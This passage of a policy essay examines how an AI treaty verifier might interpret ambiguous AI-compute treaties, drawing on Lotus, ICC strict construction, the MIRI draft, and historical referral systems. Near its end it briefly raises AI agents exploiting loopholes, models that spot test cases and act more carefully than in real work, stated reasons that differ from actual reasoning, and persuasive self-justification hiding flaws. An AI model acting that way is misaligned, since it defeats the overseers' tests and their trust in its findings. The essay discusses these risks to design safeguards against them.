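The *Lotus* judgment of 1927, reproduced by WorldCourts, applied similar thinking to gaps. Turkey had prosecuted a French officer after the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people from the Turkish ship died. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed, so it looked for a rule forbidding the prosecution and found none. A verifier that followed *Lotus* would treat conduct that the treaty does not mention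 as lawful.

States could also forbid analogy, so that a verifier could not extend a ban to something merely because it resembles what the treaty bans. This might have stopped the imaginary verifier that halved the anthrax limit by comparing each plant with the one before. But the treaty in that example banned fifty litres "or a comparable quantity", which allows for comparison, so its drafters would have had to drop those words too.

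Closed lists leave a verifier less to interpret, but the effect of an omission depends on whether the list names what is restricted or what is permitted. A chemical missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists is exempt from the strictest declaration duties. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, training runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on an approved list, so a missing technique is prohibited. A state that wants strict construction should therefore ask for lists of what the treaty forbids.

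Finally, states could permit the verdict "the text does not decide". A court normally has to name a winner, so it either fills the gap or clears the accused. Under *Lotus*, finding no violation would also mean that the conduct is lawful. A verifier with a third option could decline to find a violation without telling every other state that the conduct is lawful.

### The default in general international law

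Unless states instructed it to, an AI verifier would have no duty to read a treaty strictly. Crema (2010), in *Disappearance and New Sightings of Restrictive Interpretation(s)*, traces strict reading to the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, who thought interpreters should read "odious" clauses restrictively. The Permanent Court of International Justice and, for some decades, its successor, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), resolved doubts in favor of state sovereignty. The drafters of the 1969 Vienna Convention discussed the principle and left it out.

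The ICJ rejected strict construction as a starting point in *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), a dispute over the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua and forms part of its border with Costa Rica. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right of navigation *con objetos de comercio*. Nicaragua translated this as "with articles of trade", which would cover only boats carrying goods, and Costa Rica as "for the purposes of commerce", which would also cover boats carrying tourists. Nicaragua argued for the narrow reading because the right limited its sovereignty. The judges agreed that such limits should not be presumed, but held that courts must interpret a limit in a treaty like any other provision. They adopted Costa Rica's translation.

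One judge, Leonid Skotnikov, accepted that no automatic rule existed, but in *Separate opinion of Judge Skotnikov* he cited the Permanent Court's 1923 *Wimbledon* case for the view that restrictive reading is sometimes appropriate. Some investment tribunals have gone further and applied *in dubio mitius* to promises that states made to foreign investors. *Restrictive Interpretation of Investment Treaties* criticises these tribunals, calling the appeal to sovereignty obsolete and illogical.

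Environmental lawyers have proposed the reverse, that doubt should favour nature. Opinio Juris' *In Doubt, Favour Nature* (2026) describes support for this in the courts and constitutions of several Latin American countries, including Ecuador and Costa Rica. The principle would need much wider practice among states to become a general rule.

The parties to a new treaty need not wait for that argument to end, because the Vienna rules are defaults. States may agree on different rules for their own treaty, as the WTO's members did for anti-dumping duties. Judges may not follow such a rule, however, and those at the ICC have had the longest time to show whether they do.

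### The Rome Statute's rule

Article 22(2) of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, requires judges to read the definitions of crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. If a definition is ambiguous, judges must interpret it in favour of the person being investigated, prosecuted or convicted.

The rule came late in the negotiations. Schabas, in *Strict Construction and the Rome Statute*, finds no mention of it in the 1994 draft. A ban on analogy appeared in 1996, and a footnote mentioned strict construction in April 1998. The Rome conference adopted the full rule that summer. Schabas believes that governments were reacting to the Yugoslavia tribunal, whose judges had extended the law of war crimes to civil wars in 1995. The Rome conference kept that extension, but he reads the rule as a warning to judges not to extend the law that way again. He thinks many of the drafters worried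 less about defendants than about states, since judges who widened the definition of a crime might later attribute that crime to a government. If he is right, governments adopted the rule for much the same reason they would want one for an AI verifier.

In *Mapping interpretation by the International Criminal Court*, Manley, Tehrani and Rasiah distinguish the article's three requirements. Strict construction mostly deals with vague terms. The rule favouring the accused deals with ambiguity, where a text has distinct meanings, and the ban on analogy stops judges from reaching beyond the definition. They also note that the rule covers the definitions of crimes, the penalties and arguably the ways of taking part in a crime, but not procedure or jurisdiction.

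### What the judges did

The rule had some effect in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. In 2009 the judges confirming the charges held that the statute's ordinary mental requirement did not include recklessness. They also required a causal link between a commander's failure to control his troops and the troops' crimes, because the statute makes him responsible for crimes committed "as a result of" that failure. Earlier tribunals had not required such a link. The judges cited strict construction on both points.

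Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert took the rule furthest in a separate opinion, issued when the ICC (2012) acquitted Mathieu Ngudjolo, a Congolese militia leader. Pre-trial judges had adopted a theory from German law, under which someone who controls a crime jointly with others counts as a principal. According to International Justice Monitor (2013), she thought it inappropriate to import national principles into the statute. Schabas quotes her view that Article 22(2) overrides the ordinary methods of treaty interpretation, especially reading a text in light of its purpose. The appeals judges later accepted this form of joint liability in another case and said it did not breach Article 22.

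In other cases judges had an unclear definition in front of them and did not apply the rule.

- **Kenya, 2010.** The prosecutor wanted to investigate the violence after the 2007 election. Crimes against humanity require a "State or organizational policy", so the judges had to decide what kind of group counts as an organisation. The majority conceded that the statute was unclear on this, then chose to decide case by case instead of adopting a rigid definition. It mentioned Article 22 only as a general reason for caution. Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented, with a much narrower reading, and never cited Article 22(2) either.
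- **Ruto, 2016.** Judge Chile Eboe-Osuji discussed the rule at length in a case against Kenya's deputy president. He reasoned that Article 22(2) is itself part of the statute, so judges must read it in the light of the statute's purpose. The benefit of the doubt therefore comes in only after every other method has failed.
- **Al Mahdi, 2016.** Ahmad Al Mahdi admitted helping to destroy mausoleums in Timbuktu, which rebels then controlled, and the ICC convicted him of directing an "attack" on them. Schabas argues that in this part of the law an attack means combat, whereas Al Mahdi's group had used pickaxes and iron bars, far from any fighting. The 1907 Hague Regulations have one article for bombardment and another for property in occupied territory, and the Rome Statute's drafters followed the one for bombardment.

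Schabas concludes that the only provision the judges have read strictly is Article 22(2) itself. He argues this forcefully, but the Kenyan and Malian examples have mitigating features. The Kenyan case had no accused yet when the majority ruled, and in the Malian case Al Mahdi pleaded guilty, so his lawyers did not press the point. Other evidence still supports his general conclusion. Manley and colleagues coded ten of the court's interpretations for which of eleven Vienna elements the judges used, in what order and at what length. They found marked inconsistency and suggest that the judges' approach may not meet the requirement of strict construction, though ten cases is a small sample. *An Argument for Strict Legality in International Criminal Law* (2019) likewise describes two decades of flexible practice by international criminal judges.

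The main disagreement is about when the rule of strict construction applies. If it applies as soon as a judge sees two plausible readings, it will decide many cases. The international lawyer Dapo Akande, whom Manley and colleagues cite, takes that view and sets a low bar for ambiguity. If the rule applies only after the judge has weighed context, purpose and drafting history, it will decide almost none, because those tools nearly always favour one side slightly. The WTO's deference rule failed in much the same way. States that want strict construction from an AI verifier should therefore specify at what point in its reasoning doubt triggers the rule.

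### Objections

A strict reading benefits anyone who searches the text for loopholes, and AI agents would make that search easy. *Treaty-Following AI* lists agents exploiting loopholes, with or without a state's orders, among the main hurdles to agreements on advanced AI. The MIRI drafters defined artificial intelligence broadly, partly because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards methods it didn't cover.

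Drafters can prohibit the evasion itself. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any cluster of chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, and it also forbids splitting up a cluster to avoid monitoring. Suppose a company keeps the equivalent of fifteen H100s in each of two cities and never connects them. If the company did this to avoid monitoring, a verifier could find a violation without reading "cluster" broadly. But the verifier would have to decide why the company has two sites, and a strict verifier would resolve any doubt in the company's favor.

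Fast amendment would help more. The draft lets the head of its technical body change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The verifier could then clear the first laboratory to find a loophole, and the states could close the loophole before a second laboratory used it. That would be enough for most treaties, but the MIRI drafters think one escape by anyone would be too many.

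Another objection is that interpreters should assume the parties meant their treaty to work. One of the judges in the *Ruto* case wrote that strict construction must not go so far as to contradict the statute's object and purpose. But almost any loophole frustrates a treaty's purpose to some extent, so strict construction would have almost no effect if purpose prevailed whenever a strict reading weakened the treaty. States could instead allow the verifier to reject a strict reading only when it would leave a provision with no application, though some harmful readings would pass that test.

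Giving a state the benefit of the doubt is also less neutral than giving it to a criminal defendant. A defendant may lose years of liberty, and reading the crime narrowly does not usually take a legal right from anyone else. But a state's treaty obligations protect the other parties. If the ICJ had read Costa Rica's right narrowly out of respect for Nicaragua's sovereignty, Costa Rica would have lost part of what it had negotiated. Under an AI treaty, a country with many large laboratories would gain the most from loopholes, while a country with none would share the danger and get little in return.

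The best reply is that states can bargain around a rule they know in advance. A country that knows doubt will favour the accused can insist on clear wording for the protections it cares about, though this works better if it has some leverage in the talks. *In Dubio Mitius* (2021) defends the rule differently, arguing that some questions have no single permissible answer even after an interpreter has applied all the Vienna rules, and that courts lack the authority to expand the law where states legitimately disagree. This argument seems stronger for an AI verifier, which would have less standing than a judge to make law.

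The hardest objection to strict construction is that someone must first decide whether the text is clear. The Kenyan majority admitted that it was not, and proceeded anyway. The rule would also have no effect if the verifier never detected any doubt, and language models may well settle on one meaning for an open term without being told to. States could define doubt by a count, such as at least three members of a ten-lawyer panel disagreeing with the verifier's reading. But if each side appointed five, the accused state's five could create doubt in every case, so the panel would need members whom both sides trusted.

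### Presumptions against the accused

One rule in the MIRI draft looks like the opposite of strict construction. Under Article II, AI development that violates the training limits without the technical body's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A laboratory that trained an oversized model to forecast the weather without authorisation would count as pursuing superintelligence. The draft provides no way to rebut the assumption, although the technical body can authorise exceptions in advance, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

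The clause spares a verifier from judging a state's purpose, which it would do badly. Purpose is difficult to prove, and a government could always claim a harmless one. The drafters chose to presume a harmful purpose because they think a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a nuclear war. The presumption is also easier to defend because a state caught above the limit could have asked for permission and didn't.

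The assumption that a violator is trying to build superintelligence applies only after someone has found a violation. It does not tell a verifier how to read the limits, so states could combine it with strict construction of the thresholds, and they would have good reason to. In the fine-tuning case, if a verifier resolved a doubtful definition against the laboratory, the laboratory would automatically be assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and the possible responses include military strikes.

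A biological weapons treaty could use a milder version. The parties might agree to presume that undeclared anthrax cultures above a certain volume lack a peaceful purpose unless the state proves otherwise. In the easy cases, the verifier would no longer have to judge whether a culture had "no justification". But states would have to agree on a volume, which they have avoided doing for half a century.

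### The fine-tuning case under each reading

In the fine-tuning case, a laboratory used 8 × 10²³ operations to train a new model and 4 × 10²³ to fine-tune it. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³, but it is ambiguous about whether to add the runs together and whether the post-training cap covers new models.

A simple test for a strict verifier is to find a violation only if every permissible reading produces one. A purposive verifier would follow the aims in the drafters' notes, which are to limit the total computation behind a new model and prevent large changes to old ones. A third verifier might apply the definitions literally. The table adds three variations on the case.

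| Training of one new model | Letter of the definitions | Strict construction | Purposive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²³, then 4 × 10²³ | Breaks the 10²³ cap | No violation | Breaks the 10²⁴ ban |
| 8 × 10²³, then 1.5 × 10²³ | Breaks the 10²³ cap | No violation | No violation |
| Five runs of 9 × 10²³ | Breaks the 10²³ cap four times | No violation | Breaks the 10²⁴ ban |
| One run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Breaks the 10²⁴ ban | Breaks the 10²⁴ ban | Breaks the 10²⁴ ban |

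Strict construction differs from literal reading. In the second row, only the literal verifier finds a violation, even though the drafters were worried about old models and the total stays below the main limit.

The third row shows a risk of strict construction. The five runs total 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about the same as the draft's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that would have been well over the draft's limit. A strict verifier would allow a laboratory to reach that total in five runs, but would find a violation if a laboratory used about a quarter as much in a single run. The American or Chinese inspectors who must approve each run could still prevent this by refusing approval. A strict verifier is safer if a separate body has the discretion to refuse runs in advance.

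The results in the strict column also depend on the drafters' notes. Without them, the verifier would probably consider the definition of post-training clear and reach the literal result in the first three rows. To get the outcomes in the table, states would have to let the verifier use the notes to find doubt in the accused state's favour. They could also forbid it from using the notes to establish a violation, which would deliberately make the rule one-sided.

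A verifier allowed to answer that the text does not settle the question would do so in the first three rows. That answer seems the most accurate description of the draft. It would also warn the other parties about the loophole in the third row, which a finding of "no violation" would not.

Strict construction can also make a verifier contradict itself, because laboratories can benefit from opposite readings of the same term. The first laboratory wants fine-tuning to count as a separate run, so that the totals stay below the limit. Suppose a second laboratory gets approval to train a model with 5 × 10²³ operations and then fine-tunes it with 5 × 10²² without asking again. If fine-tuning is a separate run, the laboratory should have reported it first. If it is part of the original run, the laboratory has only exceeded its estimate by 10 per cent. The second laboratory therefore wants the two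 stages to count as one run.

A verifier that favours the accused in each case would give "training run" two meanings. If it had to keep to one, the first case would probably determine which, and a later laboratory could lose because of an earlier one's defence. *In dubio mitius* assumes that an interpreter can rank readings from more to less demanding, but sometimes, as here, the ranking depends on which laboratory is accused, and neither meaning is milder overall.

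### Getting a model to read strictly

The obvious method is to instruct the verifier to interpret the treaty strictly, but the word "strict" is a poor choice because it can also mean harsh. In the bankruptcy software experiment, most of the mixed teams chose strict tests for "undue hardship", which made it harder for debtors to discharge their loans. An instruction such as "find a violation only if no reasonable reading of the text would permit the conduct" is safer.

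It is uncertain whether a model would follow an instruction to interpret a treaty strictly. In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent closely, and their prompts failed to make it decide more like a judge. This suggests that a model may have tendencies in interpretation that instructions do not easily change. GPT-4o's tendencies were formalist, however, which should suit strict construction. Newer models may respond better to instructions.

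Developers could also train the model to interpret treaties strictly. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that AI companies already train models to follow written principles, which Anthropic calls a "constitution" and OpenAI a "Model Spec". Scale AI has marketed a military model whose training data included the law of war. A developer could train a verifier on hundreds of cases in which the right response to ambiguous text is to find no violation. But this training might also lead the verifier to clear obvious breaches.

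States could rely less on the model's tendencies by splitting up the work. One system would list the possible readings, another would judge which of them the text permits, and ordinary software would report a violation only if there is one under every permitted reading. Engineers could check the last step completely. The second step would still require judgement, but on a narrower question, and the inspectorate could record the answer.

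### Testing with paired cases

Neither a government nor a developer should take the result on trust. Each party could write its own secret test cases and deposit them with a neutral body before seeing the model. This would prevent the developer from training on the cases and the party from later selecting only those that make the model look bad.

The test would mainly use pairs of cases that differ only in which state benefits. In one version, an American laboratory fine-tunes a model above the disputed limit and China complains. In the other, a Chinese laboratory does the same and the United States complains. A state's record of concealment might reasonably affect how much a verifier trusts its evidence, but it cannot change what "training run" means. Any consistent difference between the two verdicts is therefore a fault.

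Swapping the states' names would not show whether a verifier reads a treaty strictly, because a verifier that condemned every state would pass. The test would also need cases with obvious breaches and cases that the text leaves open. Lawyers from several countries could sort them, treating a case as clear if they agree and open if they split. Four hypothetical verifiers, each given 100 clear breaches and 100 open cases, show why all three measurements matter.

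| Verifier | Clear breaches found | Open cases decided against the accused | Open cases where swapping names changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Expansive | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Toothless | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 100 | 30 if state A is accused, none if state B is | 30 |

Real results would be noisier, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Suppose the parties run 400 pairs and the verdict changes in 40 of them. If the changes are random, about 20 should hurt each state. If 30 hurt state A and 10 hurt state B, chance is a poor explanation, because random changes would produce a split at least that uneven in only about one test in 450. A split of 22 to 18 would not show bias, though the parties might still object to a verifier whose verdict changes in a tenth of the pairs.

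The tests could miss some problems. A model may recognise an invented case, especially one about an imaginary country, and behave more carefully than it would in real work. Mixing in old inspection files with the names changed would help. Lawyers may also not think of the question that later divides the parties, as happened to negotiators with zeroing.

Testing could continue after the verifier started work. Manley and colleagues coded the ICC's reasoning by hand, but software could code thousands of the verifier's findings, recording whether each relied on the text, the context, the treaty's purpose or the drafting history. If the verifier mostly cited purpose when it found violations and the text when it cleared states, the parties would have evidence that it was not reading strictly. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so this coding could only supplement the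 paired cases.

### Writing more into the treaty

States could reduce the need for any rule for resolving doubt by writing longer texts. An AI verifier makes this more attractive because it can consult a 5,000-page annex in every case, which no inspector could do. Before signature, AI systems could also test a draft against thousands of hypothetical cases and show negotiators where its clauses give conflicting results. Such a check might have led negotiators to resolve the uncertainty over fine-tuning.

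Worked examples are especially useful. The MIRI draft defines a cluster of chips by computing power and connection speed, then lists arrangements that qualify, including three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. Negotiators could add examples that do not qualify, and the parties could use both kinds as a first test of whether the verifier applies the definition correctly.

Even detailed texts leave room for dispute. The Rome Statute defines its crimes at unusual length, and the states later added the Elements of Crimes, a separate document that breaks down each crime. The Elements state that an "attack" on civilians in the definition of crimes against humanity need not be military, but judges and scholars could still disagree about what counts as an attack on a mausoleum. When drafters clarify a word in one place, readers can ask why they did not clarify it elsewhere.

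Definitions can also conflict. Article II of the MIRI draft has 20, which makes 190 possible pairs, and 40 definitions would make 780. Most pairs are unrelated, but the conflict between "training run" and "post-training" was enough to cause the problem in the fine-tuning case.

Detailed definitions also go out of date. The draft defines AI broadly to allow for changes in the technology, but acknowledges that the definition may be too broad, since it could cover a spellchecker. A precise definition would leave a strict verifier less room for argument and show a laboratory more clearly what to avoid. Detail works best for quantities, file formats and equipment. It does little for a term like "peaceful purposes", which has stayed vague because governments could not agree on anything more exact.

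## Could an AI verifier refer hard cases back to the states?

States could require a verifier to refer doubts about a treaty's meaning to them, instead of telling it how to resolve those doubts. The verifier would rule once the states had answered. France and Prussia gave their judges a similar duty in the eighteenth century. Prussia ended it in 1798, after about seventeen years, and France phased out its version between 1804 and 1837.

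### France's référé législatif

Before the Revolution, France's highest courts had issued general regulations as well as judgments, and the revolutionaries wanted judges only to apply the law. A law of August 1790 forbade courts to make regulations and required them to go to the legislature whenever they thought a law needed interpreting or a new one was needed. In the debate on this article, a deputy objected that accused people would spend a long time in prison, and the deputy presenting it replied that it dealt only with the division of powers.

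Judges could choose whether to make this *référé législatif*, or referral to the legislature, when they were in doubt. Another kind was compulsory when courts openly disagreed. Late in 1790 the National Assembly created the Tribunal de cassation, later renamed the Cour de cassation, which could quash a judgment that broke the law but could not decide the case itself. It sent the case to another court, which could repeat the quashed judgment. Belgium inherited this problem from French rule. In 1844 its justice minister went through the French solutions one by one in the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi modifiant les articles 23, 24 et 25*, a bill to reform the Belgian system.

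- 1790: if the tribunal had quashed two judgments and a third court ruled the same way, the legislature had to interpret the law.
- 1795: the question went to the legislature sooner, as soon as someone challenged the second judgment on the same grounds as the first.
- 1800 and 1807: the tribunal heard the second challenge with all its sections sitting together. An official interpretation became necessary only if a third court defied that ruling too.
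- 1828: the appeal court that received the case after two quashings had the last word on the law. This let an ordinary court overrule the highest one, and France gave it up after nine years.
- 1837: the Cour de cassation itself got the last word. Farcy, in *Bibliographie de l’histoire de la justice française (1789-2011)*, lists the law under a title about the authority of the court's rulings after two appeals.

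Answering even one question could take a lot of work. *Rapport fait par Jacqueminot*, a report to the legislature on a single referral from the Tribunal de cassation, runs to 39 pages.

Belgium kept compulsory referral for longer. Under its law of 1832, once the Cour de cassation had quashed a second judgment, the trial stopped until the government obtained an interpretive law. By 1844 the legislature had passed one such law. The minister reported that justice had stopped completely on some questions because all three branches of the legislative power had to agree on a point that three courts had failed to agree on, although the courts were much better placed to settle it. The state was also sometimes a party to the lawsuit whose outcome it was deciding. Critics had predicted most of this in 1832. The minister wanted the Cour de cassation to have the last word, with interpretive laws kept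 for cases where everyone agreed that the law was obscure.

France had abolished optional referral much earlier. In 1801, Portalis, Tronchet and colleagues argued in *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code* that no legislature can foresee everything, and that a legislator who intervenes in an ongoing dispute is as easy to mislead as a court. Article 4 of the 1804 code made it an offence for a judge to refuse a ruling because of the "silence, obscurity or inadequacy of the law", in the translation on Petroff Law Firm's *Article 4 of the French Civil Code*. Article 5 forbade judges to lay down general rules while deciding a case. French judges therefore had to fill gaps in the law themselves, but only for the parties to the case.

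States could write the same two rules for an AI verifier. The duty to rule would prevent delay, but the ban on general rules would have much less effect, because a verifier that decides thousands of similar cases can create a rule without announcing one.

### Prussia's law commission

Prussia tried to leave judges as little doubt as possible. Its code of 1794 had about 19,000 sections and, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Allgemeines Landrecht für die Preußischen Staaten*, often went into trivial detail. The drafters still expected judges to find parts of it unclear. A judge who was unsure what a provision meant had to ask a law commission, without naming the parties, and base the judgment on its answer. The parties could still appeal.

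The code treated gaps differently from vague terms, which judges referred to the commission before ruling. If no provision covered a case, the judge decided it using the code's general principles and its rules for similar cases, then reported the gap to the head of the justice administration. This division is sensible if the legislator is slow, because filling a gap with a new law might take years, whereas the commission only had to explain existing words.

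The duty to ask dated from the commission's founding in the early 1780s, before the code. Archivportal-D, a German archive catalogue, lists the commission's individual opinions and decisions from 1781 to 1808. The commission consisted of legal officials, so it could reach an answer more easily than the Belgian legislature. But the inquiries held up trials, and a royal order of March 1798 ended the duty to ask, leaving judges to interpret unclear provisions themselves.

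### Referral that lasted

The European Union has the most successful modern system for referring questions of interpretation. A national court that is unsure what EU law means can ask the EU Court of Justice, and generally must if its decisions cannot be appealed. The national court pauses the case until it gets an answer, then applies that answer to the facts. The Court of Justice does not decide who wins the lawsuit, although its answer often makes the result obvious.

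This has worked since the 1950s partly because the questions go to judges, who decide by majority and cannot leave a question unanswered. If the questions had gone to the member governments, a government that liked the uncertainty could have blocked an answer. The system is still slow, even with 27 full-time judges. National courts have recently sent more than 500 questions a year, and an answer takes well over a year on average.

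Under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), the states themselves could settle what the treaty meant. Foreign investors could bring claims against the United States, Canada and Mexico before arbitrators, but the three trade ministers could jointly issue interpretations that bound the arbitrators. In April 2001 the tribunal in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* ruled that the promise of "fair and equitable treatment" gave investors more than the minimum that customary international law already guaranteed. On 31 July the ministers issued notes stating that the promise required no more than that minimum.

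In 2002 the *Pope & Talbot* tribunal wrote that, if it had to choose, it would call the notes an amendment rather than an interpretation, but that it did not have to choose because Canada had broken the promise on either reading. Later tribunals accepted the notes as binding. But the ministers had replaced one vague term with another, the customary minimum. The tribunal in *Mondev v. United States* then observed that this minimum had developed since the 1920s, so lawyers began to argue about what it contained.

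The ministers needed less than four months because investors, who had no vote, were suing all three governments. Parties to an arms control treaty would usually be accusing one another, so they could not expect to agree as readily.

NAFTA also had a true referral procedure for a narrower question. A government that relied on a listed exception could make the tribunal ask the ministers what the exception meant. If the ministers did not reply within 60 days, the tribunal decided the question itself.

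The United States and the Soviet Union used consultative commissions, in which each side had one vote and therefore a veto. The commission under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty met at least twice a year, in private, which let officials explore compromises without embarrassing their governments. It produced agreed interpretations of treaty terms, including those on testing "in an ABM mode". Baker and colleagues quote a 1985 arms control study that described a commission of experts as perhaps the most important form of cooperation between parties.

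The commission could not settle a dispute that one side preferred to leave open. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The United States considered it an early-warning radar in a place where the treaty forbade one, and the Soviet Union insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. Construction continued for about four years while they argued, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar was a violation. A similar commission under the 2010 New START treaty stopped working when Russia pulled out of a session planned for November 2022, months before suspending its participation in the treaty.

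### When the states do not answer

In the fine-tuning case, the verifier might ask a commission of the parties whether the MIRI draft requires it to add the laboratory's two training runs together. The treaty must first establish what the laboratory may do while it waits for the answer.

If the laboratory can carry on while the states decide, it may sell the model or give copies to other organisations before the answer arrives, and nobody can reliably recall copies. If it has to switch off its computers, a long wait could cost it more than a penalty would. Baker and colleagues would reserve such shutdowns for emergencies in which a violation may still be under way. A narrower measure would seal the disputed model and let the laboratory's other work continue. Even that could be severe, because a model sealed for six months may be obsolete when the laboratory gets it back.

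The procedure also needs a deadline. NAFTA's 60-day limit would be realistic for a question that officials can answer in writing between sessions, but too short for a real disagreement about the treaty's scope. It would also be too long if the disputed training run could create something dangerous within weeks.

The states then need a rule for what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. If they decide by consensus, any one of them can block an answer, so this rule determines which states benefit from blocking.

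| If the states do not answer in time | Who gains by blocking an answer |
|---|---|
| The case stays suspended | Whoever prefers the interim measure to a ruling |
| The conduct counts as lawful | The accused state |
| The conduct counts as a violation | The accusing state |
| The verifier rules on its own reading | Whoever expects that reading to be favourable |
| A human tribunal decides | Whoever is confident of winning there |

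Suppose the accused state and the accuser each value winning the fine-tuning dispute at 100 and losing it at 0. A compromise that counts fine-tuning only above a certain share of the original computation is worth 60 to each. If the conduct is lawful unless the states agree otherwise, the accused state gets 100 by refusing to agree, so it will reject the compromise. If the conduct is a violation unless they agree otherwise, the accuser will reject it for the same reason.

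If the question goes to a tribunal and each side has an even chance of winning, both can expect 50 and should prefer the compromise. But a state that thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning expects 70 and will wait for the tribunal.

A tribunal also takes time, and the interim measure determines who benefits from the delay. A laboratory that can use its model during the case gains from every month of argument, even if it eventually loses. States therefore have to negotiate the deadlock rule and the interim measure together. The fairest combination is probably a sealed model, a short deadline for the states and a deadline for the tribunal.

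States would also have to decide whether their answer applies to the laboratory that prompted the question. Belgian courts had to apply an interpretive law to every case that was not yet final. Under that rule, states would punish the laboratory for failing to predict how they would settle an unclear text. If the answer applies only to future conduct, the states may find it easier to agree, because neither side loses the current case. But the first laboratory to find each loophole would then go unpunished.

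### A thousand questions a year

The Prussian commission and the EU court received their questions from human judges, who work slowly. If an AI verifier made 200,000 findings a year and referred 0.5 per cent of them, it would send 1,000 questions a year, about twice the load of the EU court. The agreed statement on ABM testing took years, but a commission that met twice a year would face 500 questions at each session. If a session lasted twenty working days of eight hours, the commission would have about 19 minutes for each question.

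A more realistic commission might settle 25 questions a session, or 50 a year. The backlog would then grow by 950 questions every year. To keep it from growing, the verifier could refer at most one finding in 4,000.

Grouping referrals by question would help most. The same unclear term would come up many times, so the 1,000 referrals might raise only 80 different questions, and the 20 most common might account for 700 of the cases. The commission could then resolve those 700 cases in its first session. It would still need four sessions, or two years, to answer all 80 questions, but it would not have to answer any of them again.

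Deciding which cases raise the same question is itself an interpretation. If the verifier puts a laboratory that fine-tuned one model in the same batch as a laboratory that trained five versions of a model separately, one answer could cover two different problems. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how social scientists who sort interview transcripts into themes keep a temporary "miscellaneous" category for awkward passages, and return to it to revise the themes. A verifier could do the same with cases that fit no batch. States should also be able to remove a case from a batch if they think it is different.

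Batches would be easier to discuss if they left out the parties' names, as the Prussian rule required. If a treaty covered many similar plants, a commission might not be able to guess whose case it was deciding. Only a few laboratories train the largest AI models, so in a treaty on those models the numbers would reveal whose case it was, unless the verifier altered them and mixed in some invented cases.

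Sampling would reduce the load further. The commission could answer 100 of the questions, chosen at random, and the verifier could work out the rest from those answers. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions a related idea, in which an AI agent follows its own prediction of what a court would decide. A verifier that extends the states' answers to new cases is filling gaps again, so the states could test it by showing it 80 of their answers and asking it to predict the other 20. If it predicted only 14 correctly, they would have to answer more of the questions themselves.

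### Asking a tribunal beforehand

States could also refer questions of interpretation before any real case arises. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a special human tribunal that would clarify the treaty both after incidents and in advance, by ruling on hypothetical cases. The paper calls this "jurisprudential red teaming", after the practice of attacking a system to find its weak points. Each of the paper's AI agents would make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, too many to refer one at a time. The paper suggests that the agents could eventually extrapolate from enough rulings on their own.

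The main advantage of referring a question before a dispute arises is that no laboratory has to stop work while states decide, and nobody benefits from delay. States also don't yet know whether they will be the accuser or the accused, which should make them more willing to accept a balanced reading.

The EU Court of Justice refuses to answer questions it considers hypothetical, and courts in several countries have a similar rule. Judges give better answers when two opponents who care about the result argue over real facts, because an imaginary case contains only the facts its author thought of.

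A hard case sent to the tribunal would also not go back to the states. *Treaty-Following AI* concedes that an independent interpreter could drift from what the parties intended, and that they might withdraw from the treaty as a result. The paper leaves open which principles the tribunal should apply. The parties could keep control by reviewing the tribunal's answers before they ratify the treaty and attaching the ones they accept, which would make those answers part of the agreement.

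The answers that governments reject would also be useful, because they would show which questions are still open. If governments reject 40 of the tribunal's 300 answers, the treaty could list the 40 underlying questions and require the verifier to refer any case that depends on one of them to the states. States might resist publishing the list, because every laboratory could then see where the treaty is weakest.

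### Who notices that a question is open?

Referral works only if the right cases are referred. The optional French system and the Prussian one both relied on the judge to notice the doubt. An AI verifier with the same duty would choose which of its own decisions the states could see. If it picked one meaning for an ambiguous term without noticing the ambiguity (ambiguity collapse), it would not refer the case. The states could not tell from a low referral rate whether their treaty was clear or their verifier was overconfident.

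Human courts also refer too few questions. The EU Court of Justice excuses a country's top court from referring a question only if the answer leaves no reasonable doubt and the top court is convinced that judges in other member states would find it equally obvious. In 2018 the Court of Justice held for the first time that a country had broken EU law because its top court had failed to refer a question. In that case, France's highest administrative court had decided a tax dispute by itself. Since 2021 top courts have had to give reasons when they decline to refer.

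In every finding, an AI verifier could name the other readings it considered and explain why it rejected them. This would help the accused state object, but it would not help much with a reading the verifier never thought of. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that a capable enough system might justify itself so skilfully that people could not detect the flaws.

There is little evidence on whether language models can identify open questions. In 2023 Alisa Liu and colleagues gave models ambiguous English sentences and asked them to spell out the possible meanings. Human judges accepted only 32 per cent of GPT-4's answers, compared with 90 per cent of those in the researchers' collection. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, but finding two meanings in an everyday sentence is easier than judging whether lawyers for rival governments would disagree about a treaty.

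A verifier that was good at recognising open questions could still refer too many cases. Suppose 1,000 of its 200,000 findings involve an open question, and it recognises 900 of them. If it also wrongly refers 1 per cent of the clear cases, that adds 1,990 needless referrals, and fewer than a third of the cases that reach the states involve an open question. Governments would soon complain about the workload. The operator could quickly reduce it by raising the threshold for referral, but this would also remove some of the open cases, without leaving any record of them.

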